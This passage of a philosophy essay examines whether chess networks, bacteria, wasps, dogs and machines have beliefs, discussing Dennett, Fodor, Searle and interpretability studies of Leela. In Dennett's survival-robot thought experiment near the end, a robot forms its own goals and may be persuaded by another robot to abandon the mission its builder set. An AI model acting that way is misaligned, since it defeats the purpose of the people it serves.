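That is not much structure, since the parts need not resemble sentences and there need not be one for each belief. Stich illustrates this with Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both act exactly like a woman called Mary. Ruth's program works as Mary's mind does, whereas Sally's reaches the same results by a different method, perhaps with different delays and slips. Ascribing Mary's beliefs to either robot predicts its actions equally well, so Dennett ascribes them to both. He also had a reason to want this result, because he saw no more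 reason to think that two people run the same program than that their brains have the same chemistry. If sharing a belief required sharing a program, psychologists might one day discover that hardly anyone shares a belief with anyone else, or even that nobody has beliefs.

In *Get Real*, Dennett responds to the question of whether his concession abandons his position by comparing beliefs to magnetism. People classed things as magnets because they attracted iron, and physicists later found that the atoms in them line up in a certain way. If something attracted iron without that alignment, physicists would have a more serious problem than whether to call it a magnet. Dennett likewise starts from behaviour and expects to find some suitable structure behind it. He says his whole theory would fail if a plausible believer turned out to have a head full of jello.

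This makes his theory riskier than his critics often allow, but it doesn't draw a sharp line. Even a thermostat has a part whose state changes and affects what the thermostat does next. The requirement excludes the jello and the lectern, but almost nothing that anyone seriously proposes as a believer.

### What researchers have found inside chess networks

The chess programs of the 1970s looked ahead because programmers had written them to, and a programmer could print out the line of play a program predicted. Nobody wrote such a procedure into Leela's network, so Jenner and colleagues tested whether it had learned to look ahead in training. They switched off the search program that Leela normally uses to try out continuations and studied only the network, which takes a position and proposes a move in one pass through 15 layers. Even without search, it plays strongly, with a rating above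 2600 on the website Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. They took a puzzle, altered the position slightly so that the right move was no longer right, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. The important square was the one where a piece would land on the third move, counting each side's turn as a move. In the position with the knight, that is h4, where the rook gives mate. Copying that square's numbers at layer 10 cut the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential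 remaining square cut the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of that kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a probe, a simple program that predicts something from a network's internal numbers. It identified the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a copy of the network with random numbers. Researchers now also use probes to look for beliefs in language models.

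So before Leela proposes a knight move, something in it stands for the rook move that will follow, and the first choice depends on the second. But Jenner and colleagues chose unusually difficult positions and tested only a single line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that a probe could still pick up some trace of the seventh move, though with low accuracy. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal chances. Disturbing the square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if it were comparing the two. Even so, Cruz could not say whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

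Leela sometimes reaches the right move in an earlier layer but outputs a wrong one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have proposed if its calculation had stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened. The look-ahead was still present, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But 87% of these puzzles called for a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network proposed a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the numbers in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

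It is hard to say what the network believes in these cases. Judging by its move, it believes that the quiet move is best. But its second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the chosen move in 97% of the puzzles. Fodor could say that the network had the right belief but something else prevailed, as when people see that they ought to sacrifice a piece and lose their nerve. This seems to support him, since the proposed move alone could not have revealed that belief. But Dennett never said that only the move counts. Sandmann and colleagues found that the complete engine recovers the right move if it has enough time to search, so the difference does show in the engine's behaviour under other conditions.

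In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at whatever rating the user sets. Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing the network's weights and, at each of 19 settings, removed its 128 attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, one at a time. For moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average depth at which a removal mattered increased by 0.88 of a layer, out of eight. For pawns, bishops and rooks making the same double attack, it increased by a little over half a layer. It also increased for blunders, though by less, even as they became less likely at higher ratings, so the shift does not simply reflect growing confidence in good moves.

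This result makes it harder to point to the place where a network keeps its knowledge of knight attacks, because that place depends partly on the setting. But it is not strong evidence against Fodor, because Litman measured where the heads make a difference, and a symbol can keep its meaning while different parts of a machine use it.

Fodor died in 2017, before any of these studies, but his conditions are clear enough to apply. The states in Leela clearly help to cause its moves. Whether they can be true or false is less clear, because the probe reads off a move, and a move by itself is neither. To get something true or false, we have to interpret the state as meaning that the rook will go to h4, or that it should. There is only a hint of a language of thought. Cruz found that the same component responds to a certain arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to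 five or five to seven, which suggests machinery that the network can reuse. But nobody has found a symbol for the rook that recurs in different thoughts. Jenner and colleagues' probe did read off a move in two parts, the landing square and the starting square, but they had designed it to do so.

The findings would therefore support Fodor's claim that beliefs are inner causes, but not his claim that they take the form of sentences. An old-fashioned program with a table of pieces and squares would come closer to having a language of thought than Leela does, although it plays far worse. If having sentence-like symbols made something a believer, we would have to rank that program above Leela, and perhaps above ourselves. Fodor could reply that a programmer's symbols don't have meanings of their own, but then he would be excluding the program for a reason other than its inner structure.

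In his review, Dennett was happy for Fodor to try the boldest theory first. Biologists had learned a great deal by treating genes as if they were simple expressions spelled out in DNA, and they found out where this was wrong only because they had taken it seriously. Researchers who look for future moves on particular squares are doing much the same. Dennett's stronger objection, in *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), was that Fodor and Ernie Lepore kept dividing the possible positions in two and demanding that everyone pick a side. Neither side looks quite right for the chess networks, which have inner states that matter a great deal but that nobody can yet translate into a list of beliefs.

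### Are people rational enough?

Stich raised a different objection, that a theory that starts from what people ought to believe seems bound to misdescribe them. People contradict themselves, miss obvious consequences of their beliefs, and keep believing things after the evidence for them has been discredited. He called Dennett's attachment to idealised rationality an "unfortunate infatuation" and proposed a "derationalized" version of the theory that would do without it.

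Dennett had already said in 1971 that the assumption of perfect rationality is only a starting point. When somebody does something silly, we first suppose that he didn't hear, or doesn't know English, and only later doubt his reason. In extreme cases we give up the assumption. Dennett describes an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant is in effect treating the patient from the design stance.

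*Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett's direct reply to Stich, describes a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and he hands back a dime and a penny, which is two cents too little. If the customer points this out, we expect the boy to be surprised, because we assume he believes he gave the right change, and to blush, because we assume he wants not to cheat anyone. So we can make sense of his behaviour before and after the mistake only by treating him as largely rational. It is harder to say what he believed when he made the mistake. He may have thought that 12 from 25 leaves 11, or that a dime and a penny make 13 cents, or nothing so definite. Dennett thinks there may be no right answer, and that we have to use the design stance to explain the slip.

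This account works well for slips but less well for errors that a person makes regularly. To predict a weak club player's next move, it is better to consult Maia-3, which was trained on the games of similar players, than to work out the best move. The same is true of the rival chess program whose early queen moves led a programmer to say that it thinks it should get its queen out early. He can't have attributed that belief to it by asking what it ought to believe, since a good player ought to believe the opposite. He must have relied on how the program played, which is how Stich would expect us to find out about one another. But he also expected opponents to be able to chase the queen around the board, and that prediction works only if the program is sensible enough to keep moving the queen out of danger.

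## The bacterium, the digger wasp and the dog: where in nature would belief begin?

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles until it faces a random new direction, and swims again. Receptors on its surface respond to sugars and amino acids, and a slower chemical change in those receptors records what the concentration was a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium delays its next tumble. Its runs towards food therefore last longer than its runs away from it, and on the whole it drifts towards food.

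Biologists say that a bacterium seeks food. A careful writer may put "seeks" in quotation marks to avoid implying that the bacterium wants anything. Dennett thinks we need not decide whether the quotation marks belong there. We know what the bacterium does, how it does it and why natural selection favoured this behaviour, and on his theory there is no further fact about whether the bacterium really wants food.

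One short mechanical description covers all of this behavior, so the bacterium would fail Bennett's unity condition as badly as the thermostat does. But the bacterium is more useful to Dennett, because people really do descend from single-celled organisms through an unbroken line of parents and offspring, whereas he had to imagine the steps that turned a thermostat into a believer.

### No first believer

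Dennett models this descent on an argument that there have never been any mammals, which he adapted from the philosopher David Sanford. Gustafsson (2023) sets it out in *Dennett’s prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*. The argument starts from two seemingly true claims, that every mammal has a mammal for a mother and that only finitely many mammals have ever lived. But if every mammal has a mammal mother, then a single mammal would require an infinite line of mammal ancestors, which contradicts the second claim.

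The same argument works with "believer" in place of "mammal", since a creature that has beliefs presumably had a mother very like itself. The argument is obviously flawed, but supposing that there was a first mammal or a first believer doesn't fix it. Econlib's *Prime Mammals and the Limit of Limits*, a 2025 blog post about legal age limits, follows Dennett's account of why. Mammals came from therapsids, animals that were no longer quite reptiles. We could list ten features of mammals and call the first animal born with all ten the Prime Mammal, but we could as well have listed eight, or a different ten. Animals with ten features would also have mated with animals that had nine, and produced litters containing both mammals and therapsids. Dennett advises us to "quell our desire to draw lines".

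This is good advice, but it leaves a logical problem. If it is false that every mammal had a mammal mother, then by ordinary logic some mammal had a mother who was not a mammal, and that mammal looks like the Prime Mammal again. Gustafsson calls the argument a sorites, the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, and most solutions to such puzzles rely on a theory of vague words. Some theorists say that each claim "if the daughter is a mammal, so is the mother" is very nearly true, and that the small shortfalls from full truth add up over millions of generations. Others say that there was a first mammal on any exact definition, but a different one on each. A few hold that there was a single first mammal but that we can never know which. Even on this last view, the first mammal differed too little from her mother for anything important to depend on the difference, whereas a sharp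 line between real and as-if belief is supposed to be important.

Gustafsson notes that Dennett used the puzzle mainly against arguments about free will. Dennett applied the same gradualism to minds in *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, a 2012 essay for The Atlantic. He says that before there were mammals there were "sorta mammals", and he proposes to treat understanding in the same way. On his account, a computer's central processor has no idea what arithmetic is, but it sorta understands addition because it reliably adds when instructed to. A chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger, and the simplest bacterium has sorta beliefs and sorta desires. Dennett includes people too. A small child only sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and he says he sorta understands E = mc² himself.

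Dennett calls this the "sorta" operator, and it helps explain how a mind could consist of mere mechanisms. We have to keep track of what each part is and what it does. If we say that a part sorta recognises faces, we mean that it does so well enough for a cleverer part to rely on it. We can then explain the cleverer part by simpler ones, and those by simpler ones again, down to components that he describes as unthinking and unfeeling.

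Those lowest components are a problem for anyone who takes "sorta" to mean "to a small degree". If they do no thinking at all, thinking is absent at the bottom and present at the top, and "sorta" indicates only that it comes in gradually. The word is also ambiguous, because it can describe either an intermediate stage or an imitation. A therapsid, whose descendants became mammals, was sorta a mammal in the first sense, and a wooden decoy is sorta a duck in the second. Dennett's critics think the bacterium's beliefs are like the decoy, so they could agree that it "sorta believes" without changing their minds.

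The argument from descent rules out a belief-making ingredient that must be wholly present or wholly absent and so must have arrived in a single birth. But it leaves open whether bacteria have a little of what we have or none of it, because small steps can connect two living things without making one slightly the other. Apes and apple trees, for example, both descend from a single-celled organism that lived more than a billion years ago. If we traced the line of parents from an apple tree back to that ancestor, and then came forward to a chimpanzee, we would find hardly any step at which parent and offspring differed much, yet an apple tree is not slightly an ape. Dennett uses the same example to show how large a difference gradual change can produce.

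Evolution isn't always gradual. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, points out that separate lineages sometimes join, as when simpler organisms combined to form the first complex cell, and that the result may have quite new abilities. If something similar happened in the history of minds, belief might have had a fairly definite beginning. Nobody has identified such an event, but biologists would need evidence to rule it out, because the close resemblance between mothers and daughters doesn't show that it never happened.

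Dennett came to stress the differences more. He describes four idealised kinds of creature. Darwinian creatures have only the responses they were born with, while Skinnerian creatures try things out and repeat whatever works. Popperian creatures first try things out in an inner model, where a bad idea can fail without killing them. Gregorian creatures also have words and other tools for thinking, so they can compare their models and reason about them, and people are the only full examples. Clatterbuck objected that Dennett had never explained how a Skinnerian creature could turn into a Popperian one. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) admitted that he had skimped on this and sketched some creatures in between. He wanted to keep his gradualism "while still marking plateaus". He also recommended tentatively assuming that animal minds, including those of chimpanzees, are profoundly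 different from ours.

Comprehension, a grasp of the reasons why their behaviour makes sense, is the main thing Dennett denies animals, though he allows that a creature without it may have beliefs of a sort. But someone could accept all of this biology and still think that real belief begins with the Popperian creatures, because they are the first to consult a model of the world. The plateaus would give her a principled difference without a sharp boundary, which is all that most of Dennett's critics need.

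### The wasp at her burrow

For decades, the favourite example of behaviour that only looks intelligent was a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold while she inspects the inside, then pulls it in to feed her young. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. According to the story, she does this every time, and one experimenter moved the cricket forty times. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this mindless persistence, and Dennett used the story from 1973 until at least 2003.

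The story suggests that flexibility is a mark of real belief. A wasp who wanted the cricket in the burrow, and believed she had just checked the burrow, would stop checking and pull the cricket in. Since she doesn't, it seems we were never justified in saying that she wanted or believed anything.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the observations were never as clear as the anecdote suggests. The forty rounds come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. Fabre then repeated the experiment in another colony of the same species. After two or three rounds, a wasp there dragged the cricket straight in by its antennae, and her neighbours eventually did the same. In a third place, the wasps were as stubborn as those in the first colony. Fabre believed that God had fixed the instincts of each species, and he treated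 the quick learners as exceptions.

The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test on a related wasp, moving her grasshopper each time. She stopped inspecting the nest on the fifth round one day, after four displacements the next day, and after seven returns to the nest on the last day. A popular book of 1931 by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells reported Fabre's forty rounds and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who co-founded an aerospace company, retold the story in 1963 without mentioning the Peckhams or naming Fabre, and philosophers and computer scientists got the story from him.

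Jane Brockmann's 1985 study is the most thorough test Keijzer found. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to 15 different positions around the nest, one after another. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann also thought there was a good reason for the routine, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards from the wrong position. Walter Teschner had noticed earlier that some wasps go inside to turn round. These wasps have a reason to go in even when they have just checked the burrow, and they have to learn a new manoeuvre before they can skip the visit.

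If breaking out of the loop were the test for belief, ten of Brockmann's wasps would have beliefs and twelve others would not. That is hard to accept, and the test is a poor guide anyway. A very simple device could pass it if its builder made it skip a step after five failures, while plenty of people go back to check the front door more than once. Flexibility also comes in degrees, so anyone who proposes it as the mark of belief must still answer Dennett's question of how much is enough.

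A less famous finding in Keijzer's review gives a better reason to credit a wasp with something like belief. Gerard Baerends studied a small species that hunts caterpillars and looks after several nests at once, each at a different stage. The wasp visits a nest without bringing anything, and what she finds there determines how many caterpillars she brings later. Baerends showed this by replacing the nest with a plaster one in which he could change the number of caterpillars. The effect of one inspection lasts through the day and even into the next. To predict what the wasp will do, we therefore have to know what state each nest was in when she last looked, even if it has changed since. Yet the same species repeated its visits up to twenty times when Baerends moved its caterpillars. An animal can evidently be rigid in one task and keep track of the world fairly well in another, so it makes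 little sense to apply a single test of flexibility to the whole animal.

### Learning what a signal means

The American philosopher Fred Dretske put the line elsewhere in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Many things indicate others without representing them. A tree's rings indicate its age, but that is not their function, and they can't misrepresent it. On his account, a state represents something only if its function is to indicate it. For the state to be a belief, what it indicates must also help explain why the animal moves as it does, and he argued that learning brings this about.

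Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, is sick, and leaves monarchs alone from then on. Before the bad meal, some state of the bird's brain responded to orange and black wings but did not make the bird keep away. That state now makes the bird keep away because it indicated the kind of insect that had made the bird sick. If the jay later refuses a harmless butterfly with similar wings, the state has failed in its new function of indicating that kind of insect, and we can say the bird is mistaken.

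In Dretske's view, an instinct is different. If a young bird avoids such butterflies without ever having tasted one, it does so because it inherited its wiring from ancestors that survived. The state didn't get its role from what it indicates to this particular bird. Dretske had earlier discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets point them down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. If somebody moves the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, they swim up towards the oxygen and die. Nothing that happens to a bacterium on the way up could change what its magnets make it do.

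This line is attractive because it gives a reason for excluding the bacterium and explains why a belief can be wrong. Dennett wasn't persuaded, and gave Dretske the same answer he gave Bennett, that people and animals only ever approximate a system that tracks meanings on principle. That doesn't fully answer Dretske, since an approximate learner still differs from a creature that learns nothing.

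Dennett's remarks to Clatterbuck contain a better example, though he was not discussing Dretske there. Rats that fall ill just once after encountering a particular smell will then avoid it, which psychologists call the Garcia effect. They are quick to connect smells with sickness because evolution has prepared them to. Dennett places the effect at one end of a continuum that runs from lessons an animal learns at once to lessons it hardly learns at all. The rat's avoidance is therefore partly inherited and partly the result of its own history, and it is hard to say how much that history must contribute before the rat has a belief.

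Dretske's line also falls in unexpected places. Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported in 2023 that box jellyfish, which have no central brain, learn from collisions to avoid low-contrast obstacles. By Dretske's standard they would be candidates for belief, while Baerends's wasp might not be, if she was born knowing how to adjust her deliveries to what she finds. Yet the wasp keeps up-to-date information about several nests, and the jellyfish has learned one habit. Learning is good evidence that a state's meaning affects what an animal does, but it is less convincing as a requirement for belief.

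### Barking up the wrong tree

Most people who hesitate to say that wasps have beliefs have no doubt that dogs do. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the swerve and stands under the oak, barking up into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

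Donald Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), denied that the dog thinks any such thing. He supposed that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and the tree the cat climbed last time. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person can believe something under one description and not under another, as in the case of Twain and Clemens, but nothing seems to determine which description fits the dog's belief. Davidson added that nobody could believe anything about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need soil, and he saw no sign of these in the dog.

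Davidson's main argument rested on the claim that no creature can have beliefs unless it can be surprised, which in his sense means noticing a contrast between what it believed and how things are. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket is surprised in this way when he empties the pocket and finds no coin. A believer must therefore have the concept of belief, and with it the idea of a truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Talking with others about a shared world is enough to supply that idea. Davidson thought that nothing else could, but he admitted that he did not know how to show this.

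The oak tree example shows that our sentences draw finer distinctions than the dog does. It doesn't follow that the dog has no belief, because a rough description can still be true. We could also make the description more precise by testing whether the dog goes to the place where it last saw the cat or to anything large and leafy. As for surprise, a dog that sees the cat in the maple will run over and bark there instead, correcting its mistake. The dog may or may not also think that it was mistaken, and Davidson needed to explain why it couldn't correct the mistake without having that thought.

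The psychologist David Premack asked for something close to this, beliefs about beliefs. In 1978, he and Guy Woodruff had shown a chimpanzee called Sarah films of a man with a problem, such as trying to reach bananas that hung too high. She usually picked out the photograph of the solution, which suggested that she understood what the man wanted, though not that she understood what he believed. To test for an understanding of belief, psychologists later used stories in which somebody moves an object without another person knowing. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is.

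Such children may understand more about belief than they can show in this test. But even if they lack the concept, it would be strange to conclude that a three-year-old who asks for her cup, and goes to the shelf where she left it, doesn't believe it is there. The ability to think about beliefs makes deception and teaching possible, but having a belief seems to be different from knowing what a belief is.

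Language isn't obviously necessary for the more advanced ability either. Bennett considers a monkey that gives an alarm call and asks whether it wants its companions to believe a leopard is nearby or only to climb a tree. If the others always climb a tree, we have no reason to explain the call in terms of their beliefs. But suppose they can use the news in several ways, and the monkey calls whenever at least one of them is possible. Then the only thing its calls have in common is that they lead the others to act as if a leopard were near. Bennett thinks this would be as close as an animal without language could come to wanting others to believe something.

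Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) goes further and says that belief requires a community. A trained parrot can say "red" whenever it sees something red, and it may be more reliable than some people. But according to Brandom it doesn't believe that the thing is red, because it doesn't understand what follows from what it has said. Someone who calls a ball red is committed to its being coloured and not green, and others may ask for her reasons and hold her to the consequences. To believe something is to have a place in this practice, where people treat what others say and do as correct or incorrect. A dog has no such place, since nobody takes it to have contradicted itself.

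Brandom's condition captures something that Dretske's leaves out, since being wrong by the standards of a practice is more than failing to respond as one usually does. But it seems to presuppose believers, because members of the community must notice one another's lapses before they can correct them. Brandom answers that the first norms were implicit in what people did. They might have driven off anyone who broke a custom long before they could state it. If so, the first enforcers had no beliefs in his sense, and belief emerged as their practice grew richer. Dennett similarly describes children as using words before they know what words are, with shared understanding developing slowly through the practice. So Brandom's condition doesn't identify a first believer in the history of the species either, or a moment when a child becomes one.

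Davidson, Premack and Brandom each describe something that people have and dogs mostly lack, and a theorist could reserve the word "belief" for it. Dennett instead calls states that depend on language in this way "opinions", and he still credits the dog with beliefs. The difference is partly verbal, but under the stricter usage we would need another name for a state that explains action just as belief does. In the dog, that state represents the cat as being up the oak and, together with the dog's wish to get at the cat, keeps the dog under the wrong tree.

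### Taking biologists at their word

Biologists write that plants choose, bacteria communicate, fruit flies decide and neurons prefer. In her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that we should take these descriptions literally. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she compares this with how our use of words for seeing has already changed. We learned what vision is from our own case, but nobody now thinks that a mantis shrimp has only as-if vision because its eyes are so unlike ours. She expects our use of words for thinking to change in the same way.

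She argues that when biologists say a fly "decides", they are making an ordinary factual statement, in which the word refers to the same capacity as it does in a person. She doesn't claim that such statements are true, or that bacteria have every psychological property that people have. According to the review of *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she reaches this view by elimination, finding fault with the alternative readings that the biologists are talking nonsense, using a metaphor, or using familiar words in a technical sense. The review objects that she overlooks the possibility that other species' capacities could be fully cognitive yet different from ours, and not merely a weaker version of them.

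Part of her evidence is that scientists apply the same equations to people and to much simpler things. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed for people, a decision-maker gathers evidence for two options until the total reaches a threshold. Harder choices take longer and are more often wrong. In 2014, DasGupta and colleagues trained fruit flies to choose the stronger of two odours and found that the flies fitted the model too. As the odours became more alike, the flies took longer and made more mistakes.

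Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, replies that the equations of fluid dynamics predict the flow of traffic, but nobody concludes that traffic is liquid. Two things that fit the same equation are alike in some respect, but they need not share the property the equation first described. Scientists have also not managed to apply richer models of human decisions, in which people recall their options and select a rule for choosing among them, to flies. Figdor herself allows that if the drift-diffusion model fitted a body of water, we would have good scientific reasons to deny that the water was deciding anything.

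The traffic example is a strong objection to inferring too much from a formula, but there is more reason to say "decide" of the fly than of the traffic, because the fly takes in information about two odours and goes one way or the other as a result. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), another reply to Figdor, offers a simpler account, on which biologists in most such cases are extending a sense the word already had. That sense may be behaviourist, concerned only with what a thing does. On this account *E. coli* may literally seek food, because "seek" can mean moving about in a way that tends to find it, and the quotation marks are unnecessary. It doesn't follow that the bacterium believes there is food ahead, since something can seek in that sense without taking the world to be any way at all.

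## The drinks machine, the survival robot and Swampman: borrowed meaning and meaning of one's own

A gardener who says her lawn is thirsty doesn't think it feels anything. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), compares this remark with two others. If he has drunk nothing all day and says he is thirsty, he literally has the feeling he describes, which includes a desire to drink. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" literally means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way.

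Searle says the thirsty person has intrinsic intentionality, which many philosophers call original intentionality. Like a map or a portrait, the French sentence has derived intentionality, which it gets from the people who use it. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, which in Searle's view isn't a kind of intentionality at all, any more than an imaginary friend is a kind of friend. This is probably the most influential sharp line anyone has proposed. It depends on where a thing's meaning comes from, not on how complicated its behaviour is. Searle isn't sure what to say about fleas and grasshoppers, but he doesn't think doubtful cases affect the distinction.

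Searle repeats that without this line, everything would count as mental. Water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom, looking for the easiest path and calculating the size of the rocks. This is a poor argument against Dennett, who can treat the water like the lectern, because giving it a goal doesn't help us predict its course. Searle's example of the gut is harder to dismiss. He quotes two physiologists who called it a "highly intelligent organ" because it senses the quantity and chemical composition of food and adjusts its contractions to suit. Searle thinks nobody could seriously treat this as comparable to what the brain does. Dennett could agree that the difference is enormous and still call it a difference of degree.

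### The Chinese Room

Computers need a separate argument, because what they produce can look much more like the work of a mind. Searle aimed his Chinese Room argument at a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say that he didn't, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could answer questions of this kind too, and some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story.

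Searle imagines doing the program's work himself, as the man in the earlier example who knows no Chinese and matches symbols by their shapes, following rules in English. Locked in a room, he is given a story and some questions in Chinese, though he doesn't know that's what they are, and the symbols he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about an English story equally well, but he knows that story is about a hamburger. Searle argues that a computer running the Chinese program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the Chinese story either. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

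Many of Searle's critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the piles of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that any of the symbols stood for hamburgers. This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand, no system inside him does, which is doubtful because a lot goes on in people's heads that they don't know about. But the critics haven't shown that any system inside him does understand, and Searle is right that they can't rely on the good answers alone, since he and they disagree about whether good answers are enough.

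The Chinese Room is an argument about programs, and it would apply equally to a program nobody had written. Searle thinks brains are machines, and that any other machine with the same causal powers could also think. Dennett's reply, however, is mostly about artifacts, the things people make for their own purposes.

### A coin detector goes to Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) recalls discussing with Fodor how a mental state can be mistaken. Dennett suggested starting with a very simple mistake, such as a vending machine accepting a slug, a worthless disc of about the right size and weight. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that such artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett had assumed that Fodor agreed with him on this point, and he built the essay around the vending machine.

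Dennett calls the part of the machine that tests coins a "two-bitser", after American slang for a quarter. A quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. We could say that Q means "US quarter here now". Some slugs also put the device into Q, and we call these cases mistakes. The mechanism still works normally in these cases, because it responds to those slugs as lawfully as it does to quarters. They are mistakes only because the people who made and own the machine want quarters.

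Suppose somebody now installs the same device in a drinks machine in Panama. American mints struck the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and an ordinary vending machine can't distinguish the two coins. The device still goes into the same physical state when it accepts a coin, but its new owner wants balboas, so quarters now count as slugs, as balboas did before. The state means something different, although nothing inside the device has changed.

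Dennett asks when the meaning changed. After ten years of accepting quarters, the device might "misidentify" its first balboa as a quarter out of habit. Adding a counter to keep some record of its past doesn't help us decide. In Dennett's view, the answer depends on whether somebody chose the device for its new job. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it detects balboas, its first acceptance of a balboa is correct. If it reached Panama by coincidence, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody has noticed its usefulness and put it to work.

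Fodor and Searle could accept all this, since they think the device doesn't really mean anything by its states anyway. They disagree with Dennett when he says the same about people. He imagines that a man called Jones is taken to a planet that has "schmorses" instead of horses. Only a biologist with special equipment could tell the two apart. Jones looks out of a window and sees a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about whether he wrongly believes he sees a horse, rightly believes he sees a schmorse, or is so confused by the journey that he believes neither. Dennett thinks there is no more of a hidden fact about what Jones believes than about what the coin detector's states mean.

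Most people will feel sure that Jones thinks he sees a horse, so Dennett has a more persuasive example, adapted from Hilary Putnam's thought experiments about meaning. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. The gas has always been methane, but the tribe knows no chemistry. When visitors show them some acetylene, they call it glug too. That is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas of that general family. Nothing they have ever done or thought seems to settle which it means, and Dennett concludes that there is no fact of the matter.

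He is probably right about glug, but the example shows only that a thought's meaning can be somewhat unsettled, not that it is borrowed. Bennett complains that Dennett conflates the two, and points out that even a follower of Descartes could think some thoughts are vague. The tribe's thoughts about glug could have a meaning entirely their own and still be vague about acetylene.

### Four centuries inside a robot

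Dennett has another argument that human meaning is borrowed. Suppose somebody wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to live that long is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule. The capsule will need energy and protection until the year 2401, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to provide them. He could install it in a spot with plenty of sun and water, but it would be stuck there if somebody decided to build a motorway through the site. It would be safer to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move out of danger and find new sources of energy. Dennett notes that plants roughly follow the first strategy and animals the second.

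The sleeper can't steer, so the robot must work out its own plans. It has to recognise fuel, anticipate dangers and learn from its errors. If other people build such robots too, it will have to compete with them for energy and lubricants, or form alliances with them when that helps. To do all this, it will almost certainly need to monitor its own internal states, and it will be able to report on them and comment on what they mean, which the two-bitser could not do. The robot will also form its own goals in service of its original one, and some of these may occupy it for a century. Another robot may even persuade it to abandon its original mission for a different one.

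On the view Dennett attacks, the robot does no real planning or deciding, because people built it to serve somebody else's ends. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things in much the same way in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Genes can't see, move or plan, and the bodies that carry them are survival machines, which exist because they helped their genes to last. People can ignore this purpose, for example by using contraception, just as the robot can abandon the sleeper. Dennett therefore argues that if the robot's meaning is only borrowed, ours is too. He writes that "a shopping list in the head" is no different in this respect from a list on paper.

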